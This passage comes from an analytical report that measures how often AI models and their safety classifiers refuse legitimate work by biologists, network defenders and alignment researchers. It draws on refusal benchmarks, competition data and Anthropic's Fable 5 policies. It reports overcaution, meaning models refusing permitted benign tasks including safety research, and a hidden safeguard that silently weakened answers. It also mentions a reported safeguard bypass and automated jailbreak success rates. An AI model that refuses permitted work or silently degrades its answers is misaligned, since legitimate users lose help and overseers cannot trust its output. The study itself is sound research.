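| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 0.06 |
| Eight other models | 0.4% or less | 0% to 8.9% | About 0 to 0.09 |

Thirteen of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused 6% or less of the benign prompts, which is consistent with SecureBio's finding that most models rarely refuse harmless biology prompts. The other six had high refusal rates, and four of them are from Anthropic. Applied Scientific Intelligence's public *RefusalBench* leaderboard later listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%, although two of the three AI judges had changed by then.

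Anthropic's refusal rates also varied by task within the benign prompts, all of which concerned human proteins. Its four models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. The stability figure is based on only three prompts, but the enzyme figure is based on eight. The four models' average of 44% is therefore a poor guide to how often they would refuse an enzyme engineer.

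Weidener and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the models, on a subset of 36 prompts, that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 42% to 62% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 92% to 100% for Opus 4.7. The subset had only 12 benign prompts, so the increases may be chance, but nothing suggests that the statement made either model more willing to help. With the statement included, neither model answered any borderline or dual-use prompts. One would expect this of a sensible filter, since anyone can type such a statement.

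### Youden's J and what it rewards

Youden's J measures how well a test separates two groups. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = d − f

Weidener and colleagues use the refusal rate on dual-use prompts for *d* and the rate on benign prompts for *f*. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, the best of the 19. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J is only 0.038. A perfect test would have a J of 1, and a coin flip would have a J of 0. A negative J means the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones, as most combinations did in the test by Wintermute and colleagues.

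Ranking models by J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed danger and a percentage point of wrongly refused work. This conflicts with Anthropic's argument for a safety margin. Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt and Grok 4.20 let 18% through, so a developer who fears a catastrophe could reasonably prefer Opus 4.5 despite its lower J.

That defence doesn't apply to the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The older model already refused all the dual-use prompts, so the newer one could not refuse more of them, yet its refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. On this test, legitimate users lost a great deal and safety did not improve. Opus 4.7 may have become harder to jailbreak, which the benchmark doesn't test.

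J also depends on which requests a tester labels as dangerous. A protein that binds to a *Staphylococcus* toxin could lead to a treatment, just as one that binds to cobra toxin could lead to an antivenom. Refusing the *Staphylococcus* request improves a model's J in RefusalBench, but refusing the cobra request counts as blocking routine research in BioSecBench-Refusal. The same filter could therefore look well calibrated in one test and obstructive in the other.

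Weidener and colleagues offer an alternative version of J that replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 openly harmful ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, so its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. It ranks eighth of 19 by the paper's main measure and third of 22 on the public leaderboard, which uses the alternative. A J quoted from this benchmark is therefore ambiguous unless the version is stated.

### BioTIER and the high scores

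*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, measures both dangerous answers and refusals. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which are divided into three sets. The first contains 249 prompts about the most dangerous knowledge, which a model should refuse to answer for almost everyone. The second contains 149 about dual-use research, which a model should refuse to answer for the public but answer for verified scientists. The third, BioTIER-permit, contains 144 that a model should always answer, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

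The team sent each prompt to 52 models ten times, as a single message without tools. On BioTIER-permit, most models answered more than 98% of the time. The lowest rates were 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, while other Claude models answered between 86% and 89% of the time. Marshall and colleagues call over-refusal a "minority failure mode", which is accurate by number of models. But many of the 52 are old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the count doesn't reflect how many scientists use each model.

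The team also found evidence that stricter safeguards need not interfere with harmless work. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on BioTIER-permit barely changed. By July, nearly all of its refusals came from Google's filter. Provider filters can therefore distinguish at least these two sets of prompts.

Marshall and colleagues emphasise that most refusals by the two strictest models were on topics close to the boundary of risk. Ten of the 24 topics in BioTIER-permit are close to that boundary, including virology, epidemiology and biosafety rules. Their supplementary data allow a breakdown that counts a prompt as refused if the model declined it at least seven times in ten.

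| Model | Topics near the boundary (60 prompts) | Other biology (84 prompts) | All 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 refused (38%) | 10 refused (12%) | 33 refused (23%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 refused (35%) | 7 refused (8%) | 28 refused (19%) |

The pattern supports the team's description, but people who work near the boundary still face refusals of harmless requests. Marshall and colleagues had judged all six prompts about how pathogens evolve harmless, yet Sonnet 4.6 refused five of them. Vaccine designers and public health laboratories have to understand this subject.

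Sonnet 4.6 refused 146 of the 149 prompts in the dual-use set. One of the set's prompts comes from a scientist who wants help with a protocol because the experiment keeps weakening a virus. Another asks for help revising a vaccine proposal after a safety committee raised concerns. BioTIER counts each refusal as a success because the model had no reliable information about who was asking, but if the user were a verified scientist, the same refusals would block legitimate work. If a virologist sent all 293 prompts from the two sets, Sonnet 4.6 would refuse 179 of them, or 61%, compared with 23% for the other set alone.

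### Why one model gets such different scores

Several models took both BioTIER-permit and RefusalBench, so their results can be compared directly.

| Model | Refused in BioTIER-permit | Refused in RefusalBench, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
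| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

The subject matter accounts for much of the difference. Every RefusalBench prompt is about protein design, and most ask for a multi-step procedure. BioTIER-permit covers all of biology, mostly with short questions about concepts, and only six of its 144 prompts are about protein engineering. A model that refused 58% of those six and nothing else would still score 97.6%, close to what GPT-5.5 achieved. A high score on a broad benchmark, like a developer's average over all traffic, can hide the fact that a model is nearly useless for one speciality.

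Timing explains little of the difference between the two teams' results. Both tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in May. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.5 and three other models in July, scores on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. Refusals of hazardous prompts changed much more, so timing matters a lot when comparing safety.

Refusal rates may also depend on how researchers access a model. Weidener and colleagues connected directly to Anthropic but reached every other company's models through intermediaries, which may add their own filters. Kimi K2.6's result is the most suspicious. The model answered more than 70% of the hazardous and dual-use prompts in BioTIER, so it is hard to believe that it would refuse nine in ten requests about human proteins on its own. An intermediary's filter or a technical fault could explain the result, but neither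 team investigated it. GPT-5.5's high refusal rate is more plausible because Wintermute and colleagues, who ran the model partly in OpenAI's own software, also found that a filter blocked 40% of routine tasks.

The teams also meant different things by harmless work. Marshall and colleagues used knowledge that anyone should have, Weidener and colleagues used design work on a human protein with no security warning attached, and Wintermute and colleagues used research that a journal had already published. Wintermute and colleagues state that an ideal agent might still refuse some of that research. Their 74% is therefore a rate of blocked legitimate work, and Anthropic could say that it intended some of those blocks. That would be harder to say about the human proteins in RefusalBench, because the filters on those Claude models were supposed to target weapons and allow most other biology.

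### From test prompts to a biologist's working week

None of the three benchmarks measures how often working biologists are blocked, because the testers chose the prompts and gave each one equal weight. The results may overstate the refusal rate, since biologists also use chatbots to write emails, fix code and summarise papers, and probably have few of those requests refused. They may also understate the disruption, since a research project may return to the same forbidden subject every day, and a single refusal can halt a long automated task. Measuring the real rate would require a sample of what biologists actually send, either from a developer's records or from volunteers.

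A model can refuse a large share of benchmark requests and still refuse very few queries in real traffic. Anthropic's two-stage filter would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.6 had the same average and refused 32% of harmless protein-design requests, such requests could make up at most about one query in 650. That share seems plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, so both rates could be accurate.

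All three tests also predate the current models. None of them includes Fable 5, whose biology filter Anthropic loosened in August.

Two of the benchmarks come from LatchBio and Applied Scientific Intelligence, which would benefit commercially from fewer refusals. Both want AI models to do biological research and can't offer customers an agent that stops halfway. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a senior author of the benchmark, says of using AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration." SecureBio has a different potential conflict because several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the design or analysis. RefusalBench is the easiest for outsiders to check because its main prompts are public. LatchBio has released only two of its 107 tasks,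 and SecureBio shares BioTIER on request.

Personal accounts can show what a refusal leads to, which a benchmark can't. One researcher, responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines, asked three chatbots to help choose parts of the virus for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, but DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher is now preparing to test the result in the laboratory. The account doesn't give the prompts or model versions, but the outcome fits the benchmarks. In RefusalBench, all four Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1%.

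An attacker could switch models just as easily. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts they thought a model should refuse when the public asks, which reduces the harm that blocking them on another model can prevent. However, BioTIER records whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a model is dangerous because of that lead, a strict filter on the strongest model still protects the public for those months, but the vaccine researcher has to use a weaker model during that time.

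## Security professionals: refusals of defensive work

There is a small public record of what people who defend computer networks ask chatbots, but none for working biologists. The record comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams keep live systems running while professional attackers try to break in. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, used this record to measure how often models refuse to help defenders.

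### Refusals during a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each consisting of one message and one reply from one of three models released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of messages, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The students had permission to do this work, so the models were refusing legitimate requests.

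The overall rate is almost exactly the average of the three models' rates, which suggests that each model handled about a third of the exchanges. If the models received different messages, those differences may explain some of the gap between their rates.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
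| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening is an odd task to come first, because it only makes a computer more difficult to attack. The paper doesn't give the number of messages for each task, so the 43.8% could come from as few as 7 refusals in 16 messages.

The counting method adds more uncertainty. A program searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help", but also for "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a computer virus could easily contain either of the last two, so the program probably overcounted refusals of malware questions.

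Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, whereas the program had marked 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their published rates upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The program marked only 12.2% of all replies, so the sample must have included a disproportionate share of marked ones. If it contained 100 marked and 100 unmarked replies, the 80% agreement between the program and the researchers means that 65 of the marked replies and 5 of the unmarked ones were real refusals. Applying those proportions to all 2,390 exchanges gives about 294 refusals, almost the same as the 291 the program counted.

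The 12.2% figure may therefore be about right, but roughly a third of the replies the program counted as refusals probably were not, and it missed a similar number of actual refusals. These errors make the comparisons between tasks much less reliable than the total.

### Attack vocabulary and claims of permission

Messages containing at least one of eleven attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for all other messages. The comparison group is the rest of the collection, although Campbell and colleagues describe those messages as equivalent in meaning. Students who used the attack terms may also have made riskier requests.

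The percentages imply that only about 120 messages contained the terms and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so about seven in eight refusals involved none of the eleven words. In a further test, the researchers tried to predict refusals from attack terms and claims of permission alone and got an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Using a numerical summary of the whole message, they got 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to what a message was about than to particular words. The company's summary for general readers, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), emphasizes vocabulary more than these results support.

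Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. The model refused students who used phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. The rate was 50% for messages that contained both an attack term and a claim of permission. Campbell and colleagues present this as the highest rate in their data, but the other percentages imply that it is based on about ten messages.

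The researchers also had a language model remove the claims of permission from messages, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper describes rewriting the messages that models had refused. If the researchers resubmitted only those, the rate could only fall, and it would probably have fallen somewhat even without rewriting, because models don't always give the same reply twice.

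In the paper's example, a student asked Llama for a tool to train a competition team. The tool would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused, then helped when the request no longer mentioned training others. Guessing passwords on a whole network is an attack technique, so the refusal wasn't clearly a failure to recognise defensive work.

Being more suspicious of users who say they have permission could be rational. Only about one in twenty of these genuine defenders said they had it. If, hypothetically, three in ten attackers say so, the claim multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by about six. Campbell and colleagues suspect something similar, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. They conclude that permission should reach the model through a channel that users can't type into.

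The study doesn't show whether the refusals harmed anyone's defence. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. Their concern about AI agents is still plausible. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent cleaning up after a break-in may skip the step and report that the job is done. Such agents also tend to have instructions stating that they are authorised, and statements of that kind did not help the students.

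### Anthropic's four categories over a working day

Refusals in the competition data are hard to classify as mistakes or policy, because the three developers hadn't published detailed rules for such requests. Anthropic published its rules for Fable 5 after the model returned from a suspension in July 2026. The rules sort activities rather than people into four categories, so one person's working day can include all four. The examples below apply these rules to three jobs.

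| Category | Penetration tester | Malware analyst | Ordinary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Getting a test program past a client's antivirus software | Modifying a captured virus so that it runs in a laboratory | Seldom anything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking in, gaining administrator rights, moving to other machines | Rebuilding the exploit that let a virus in | Writing an exploit to prove that a bug is serious |
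| Low-risk dual use | Scanning a client's public systems | Researching criminal forums | Finding flaws that existing tools can already find |
| Benign | Studying for a certificate, explaining known flaws | Taking a virus apart to see how it works, reading logs | Debugging, fixing known flaws, configuring a firewall |

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two rows. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but bans them because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. In the third row, it expects to allow many requests and block "a large fraction" as part of its safety margin. It regards a block as a likely false positive only in the last row.

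A malware analyst's benign and prohibited tasks are closely related. Reverse engineering a virus is benign, but modifying or debugging one is prohibited, and an analyst may do both to the same file within an hour. The classifier's accuracy matters less to a penetration tester, because most of the job is prohibited.

An invented example shows how much the choice of error rate matters. Each person sends 1,000 legitimate requests. The classifier blocks every prohibited or high-risk request, half of the low-risk ones and 5% of the benign ones.

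| | Penetration tester | Malware analyst | Ordinary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited or high-risk requests | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Low-risk requests | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Benign requests | 200 | 800 | 980 |
| All blocks | 710 | 190 | 59 |
| Blocks of benign requests | 10 | 40 | 49 |

The safeguard refuses 71% of the penetration tester's legitimate requests and about 6% of the developer's. Yet the false-positive rate for benign requests is 5% for all three users, and the penetration tester has the fewest such errors. A company that reported only errors on benign requests would find no concentration on security professionals, even if it broke the figures down by profession.

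Among the competition tasks, hardening, incident response, log analysis and most malware analysis are benign under Anthropic's rules. If Fable 5 refused those tasks as often as the older models appear to have, nearly all the refusals would be errors. The password-guessing tool, however, would be high-risk, and Anthropic would intend to block it.

One of Anthropic's rules depends on what other AI models can do, rather than on the type of activity. At launch, Fable 5 was supposed to help find software flaws that other widely available models could find, but not flaws that only it could find. A developer who asks for a code check doesn't know which kind the code contains, and a classifier can't determine that from the request. The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December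 2021, an AI model that could find it would have given attackers something new, but now every scanner detects it.

### What security researchers reported in June

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out on 9 June. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, who wrote on X that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. According to the same article, security veteran Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

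These examples come from two people, and neither said how many attempts they made. People also tend to post about the most absurd refusals, so the examples can't show how often such refusals happened. They do show that the classifier blocked some requests its designers meant to allow. Anthropic's benign list includes secure coding, news and general descriptions of security topics. The blog post could be less clear, because Fable 5's checks also cover text that the model reads, and security blogs often include working attack code.

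An article reposted on longform.social describes another tester whose requests went to Opus 4.8. It suggests that the classifiers might be detecting the topic of cybersecurity instead of separating harmful requests from harmless ones. That would explain both complaints, but the topic alone can't have been the trigger, because other security questions went through.

### Concepts pass and operations fail

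Anthropic's rules let people learn about attacks but are meant to stop the model from carrying them out. This helps explain why Fable 5 answered every computer security question in the unsigned exam test but reportedly refused nearly everything related to cybersecurity in Vals AI's tests.

Education, certification and widely known security practices are all on the benign list. The classifiers' training should also make them less likely to flag these subjects than a defender's daily work. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it trained them on harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on a computer, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Classifiers trained this way should be most sensitive to commands, scan results and passwords, which fill a defender's working session but don't appear in a textbook question about encryption.

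Anthropic's own attack tests show how similar attack and defense can look. In its launch announcement, the company says some tasks in one test were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Criminals do this to hold files for ransom, but administrators also do it to protect backups, and nobody can tell which it is from the command without knowing who owns the server.

Anthropic blocked almost all of biology, so Fable 5 refused even high-school exam questions on the subject. In cybersecurity, Anthropic mostly blocked particular kinds of activity. An evaluator who relied on exam questions would therefore find Fable 5 useless for biology students but wrongly conclude that it was suitable for penetration testers.

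Fable 5.1's classifiers block nearly all practical cybersecurity work. They fired consistently on every cybersecurity capability test Anthropic tried, so the company treats the model's performance on those tests as nearly identical to that of the older Opus 4.8. A penetration tester who chooses Fable 5.1 for this work gets Opus 4.8 instead.

### The suspension and the stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export controls, after an outside report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic said in its June statement on the suspension that it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States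 could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. It found in tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws, and it described Fable 5's actions as routine defensive work. Anthropic had reasons to play down the report, but critics could check its claim because it named the other models.

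The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

By Anthropic's own categories, these extra blocks were errors. They also affected programmers, who send so much of Claude's traffic that errors on their requests show up in the average and can lose the company business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The article covers the September update, which was meant to reduce these interventions.

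If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the July change made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence is that a wide safety margin stops small tricks from reaching dangerous material. That is a reason to have a margin, but it doesn't show how wide the margin should be. Still, the alternative in June was no Fable 5 at all, and most programmers would probably have preferred the stricter classifier to that.

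### The 60% reductions in Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and claimed in its announcement that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Axios describes the change as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because an intervention can be a correct block.

Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, including ones Fable 5 was not supposed to look for, but it still may not write exploits for them. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 requests that the new policy would count as wrongly blocked, and 45 of them were searches for vulnerabilities. If the policy change unblocks all 45 and better classification unblocks another 15, wrongful blocks fall by 60% overall but by only 27% among the other 55 requests.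 Anthropic hasn't said how much each change contributed.

The effect of the 60% cut also depends on whether "before" means the June launch or the stricter July version. If the July classifier had raised false positives from 100 to 150, a 60% cut from there would leave 60, which is 40% below the June level. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 is expected to have significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", which suggests that the update did more than undo the July increase. But the card doesn't tie the 60% figure to that comparison.

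The same document describes a test that comes close to measuring how often defenders are blocked. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. This is good evidence that secure coding and incident response became easier with Fable 5.1. The test would leave out penetration testers' sessions because they include attacks, so it can't show the same for their work.

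Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 stricter than its other models because it is better at attacks. With safeguards off, the underlying model produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the attempts were easier than real attacks, but the difference between the two models is large enough to justify more caution with exploits.

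Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks in total than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

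If cybersecurity and biology account for nearly all blocks, these percentages imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. So although Anthropic restricted biology more completely, the cybersecurity filter blocked its users about three times as often, probably because so many of them write software.

The first 60% cut is in false positives and the second is in all blocks, including correct ones, so multiplying them does not show that cybersecurity errors have fallen by 84% since the summer. Neither figure is specific to a profession. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so most of the gain must have gone to people who seldom do either. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

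### Attackers who pose as defenders

Anthropic blocks some work it knows to be legitimate, mainly because an attacker can send the same request and claim the same permission. A penetration tester has a contract with the client, but the classifier has no access to it, so an AI developer that can't verify the claim has to help both the tester and the attacker or neither.

The safeguards do make attacks harder. In a test that SC Media describes, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with simple offensive tasks and could go back and try again after each block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", since attackers with enough time and money will keep testing them. The protections still help against the many attackers who have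 little time or money.

Campbell and colleagues object that refusals burden defenders more than attackers. Attackers can choose models without safeguards or remove the safeguards from an open one, while defenders usually have to use the products their employers approve. A hospital's security team can't send its network logs to an unknown service just because its usual model refused to read them. By this argument, blocking requests gives attackers a relative advantage even if the safeguard always identifies a request's purpose correctly.

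The strength of the objection depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's model that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and better supporting software. It also describes a group that matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. According to SC Media, Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models with weaker protections within six to twelve months. With each such release, a block prevents less harm while still obstructing just as much defensive work.

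The objection is therefore persuasive for tasks that many models can already do, such as finding common flaws or explaining how a virus stays on a computer. Blocking these tasks slows defenders and protects almost nobody. The objection is much weaker for the hardest exploits, where Anthropic's best models were far ahead of Opus 5 in the Firefox test. Blocking those can give defenders months to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's original rule followed this logic by restricting only vulnerabilities that other models couldn't find.

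Some defenders can benefit from the model without prompting it directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that direct access is the riskiest kind, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only a finished product, such as a patch. Pogorelec notes that business customers can use Mythos 5.2 this way through Claude Security, which scans their code. This suits developers who want a bug fixed, but it doesn't help penetration testers, whose clients pay them to find out whether a break-in works.

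## AI and alignment researchers: individual reports without a measured rate

The cybersecurity competition produced a record of defenders' requests and which ones the models refused. Nobody appears to have published a similar record for AI researchers, including alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The evidence that safeguards obstruct these researchers consists of individual reports and a few tests of related questions.

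### Why safety research can look like misuse

Researchers who study how models respond to dangerous requests have to quote some, including requests about weapons and hacking. Those who study deception may ask a model to write the lies that a monitoring system should catch. Some researchers deliberately train a small model to behave badly so they can study the cause, and their code resembles the code for training a commercial model.

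David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 paused chats about published alignment papers. Zvi Mowshowitz used the model for his own writing and programming, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) he mentions only one block. It came when he asked about the model's system card, a public 319-page document that discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks at length. Neither report shows that a safeguard was aimed at alignment research, because material that the documents quote or discuss could have triggered the biology or cybersecurity classifier.

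An experiment in that system card shows that the safeguards can interfere with one kind of safety research. Anthropic ran about 440 automated investigations in which one AI model tried to get Fable 5 to cooperate with misuse, a common way to test a model's alignment. The safeguards redirected requests to Opus in over half of the conversations. Most of these blocks were probably correct under Anthropic's rules, since the requests were attempts at misuse. But an outside researcher who ran the same test would often be studying Opus instead of Fable 5, much as outside evaluators were when they tested Fable 5 on science questions. Anthropic could avoid this by running its main tests on Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards.

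### The restrictions on copying Claude and building rival models

Two of Fable 5's restrictions concern AI development. One covers distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said at launch that it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the copies could lack proper safeguards. Requests that look like part of such an attempt go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

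The other restriction covers the development of frontier models, the most capable ones. Anthropic's examples are pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a new model its first huge body of text), the infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and chip design. The company worries about speeding up developers who build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it says it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier also stops people who ignore the terms. Anthropic says the restriction is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

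Both restrictions also protect Anthropic's business, which Mowshowitz thinks the company is entitled to do. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that Microsoft doesn't stop people from using Windows to write competing software.

Some alignment research closely resembles the work that the restrictions target, whatever its motive. A researcher who wants to know when an unwanted behavior first appears during training may need to build a pretraining pipeline for a small model. Another might train a small model on thousands of Claude's answers to see which traits carry over, which is literally distillation. In its descriptions of the restrictions, Anthropic doesn't explain how the classifiers distinguish such projects from a competitor's.

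### The hidden safeguard and its reversal

Anthropic described the distillation restriction in the launch announcement, but mentioned the frontier development restriction only in the system card. The frontier development restriction at first weakened Fable 5's answers silently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour, and switching in a small set of retrained weights.

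The hidden safeguard made one statement in the announcement slightly wrong. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of the total. This group included the sessions with the hidden safeguard, because they had no fallback either. They were an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so excluding them would barely have changed the percentage.

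The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives, but Anthropic now considered choosing it "the wrong tradeoff".

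Attackers can learn from a visible block which wordings fail and adjust a request until it passes. The developer then has to block a wider range of requests, so making the safeguard visible probably increased the number of harmless requests it blocked. Mowshowitz still prefers a visible downgrade that happens ten times as often as a hidden one, because hidden downgrades would make far more people suspicious than they affected.

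Users couldn't have settled such suspicions themselves, because they couldn't tell from the answers alone how often the safeguard affected them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of Fable 5's answers are disappointing for ordinary reasons and that the hidden safeguard spoils every answer it affects. If it affects 0.03% of all traffic, it causes only about one in 170 disappointing answers. For an organisation that has 30% of its requests affected, it causes about 90% of the disappointing answers that organisation receives.

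Researchers have another reason to prefer visible blocks, because a silently weakened answer goes into an experiment's data as if it were genuine, while a refusal leaves a gap. A weakened answer could also look like misconduct by the model. The UK AISI tests whether Claude models secretly compromise safety research, and Anthropic's risk assessment considers whether its models might undermine research at other AI developers. An evaluator who saw Fable 5 give poor help with a training pipeline could have mistaken the safeguard for sabotage.

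Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June to describe the visible version of the safeguard. The new description does not estimate how much traffic this version affects, so there is less public information about its reach than there was for the hidden version.

### What testers have measured

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse to help with AI safety research by giving them single requests for help with code that has a clear safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model Anthropic had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same model with its safeguards on, so this is evidence that the classifiers seldom prevent people from getting help with simple safety code. The evidence is limited because Anthropic doesn't say how it counted requests that Opus 4.8 answered instead, and because a short coding request is unlikely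 to contain the quoted attacks that fill many alignment papers.

The UK AISI gave models longer tasks as research agents inside a simulated AI company. Mythos 5 never fully refused to help with safety research. It partially refused in 7.2% of cases, less than half the rate of the earlier Mythos Preview (14.6%), Opus 4.8 (15.5%) and Opus 4.7 (18.1%). These figures cover only refusals by the models themselves. They don't include blocks by Fable 5's classifiers because the institute tested Mythos 5.

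Older models were more reluctant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports frequent refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5. The motivation for the research influenced refusals most, and the models refused safety-relevant work more often than general work.

Mentioning safety can cause a refusal. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment from November 2025 in which four models from Anthropic and Google were asked to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones. Some of the models refused more often when the request included the words "for AI safety research", even though the task was the same. The students in the cybersecurity competition had a similar experience when they said they were authorised.

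None of these tests measured how often Fable 5's classifiers block alignment researchers' real work, and there appears to be no published rate from 2025 or 2026. The tests give some reason to think the model itself has become more willing to help, but that makes no difference when a classifier diverts the request first.

### What individual reports can establish

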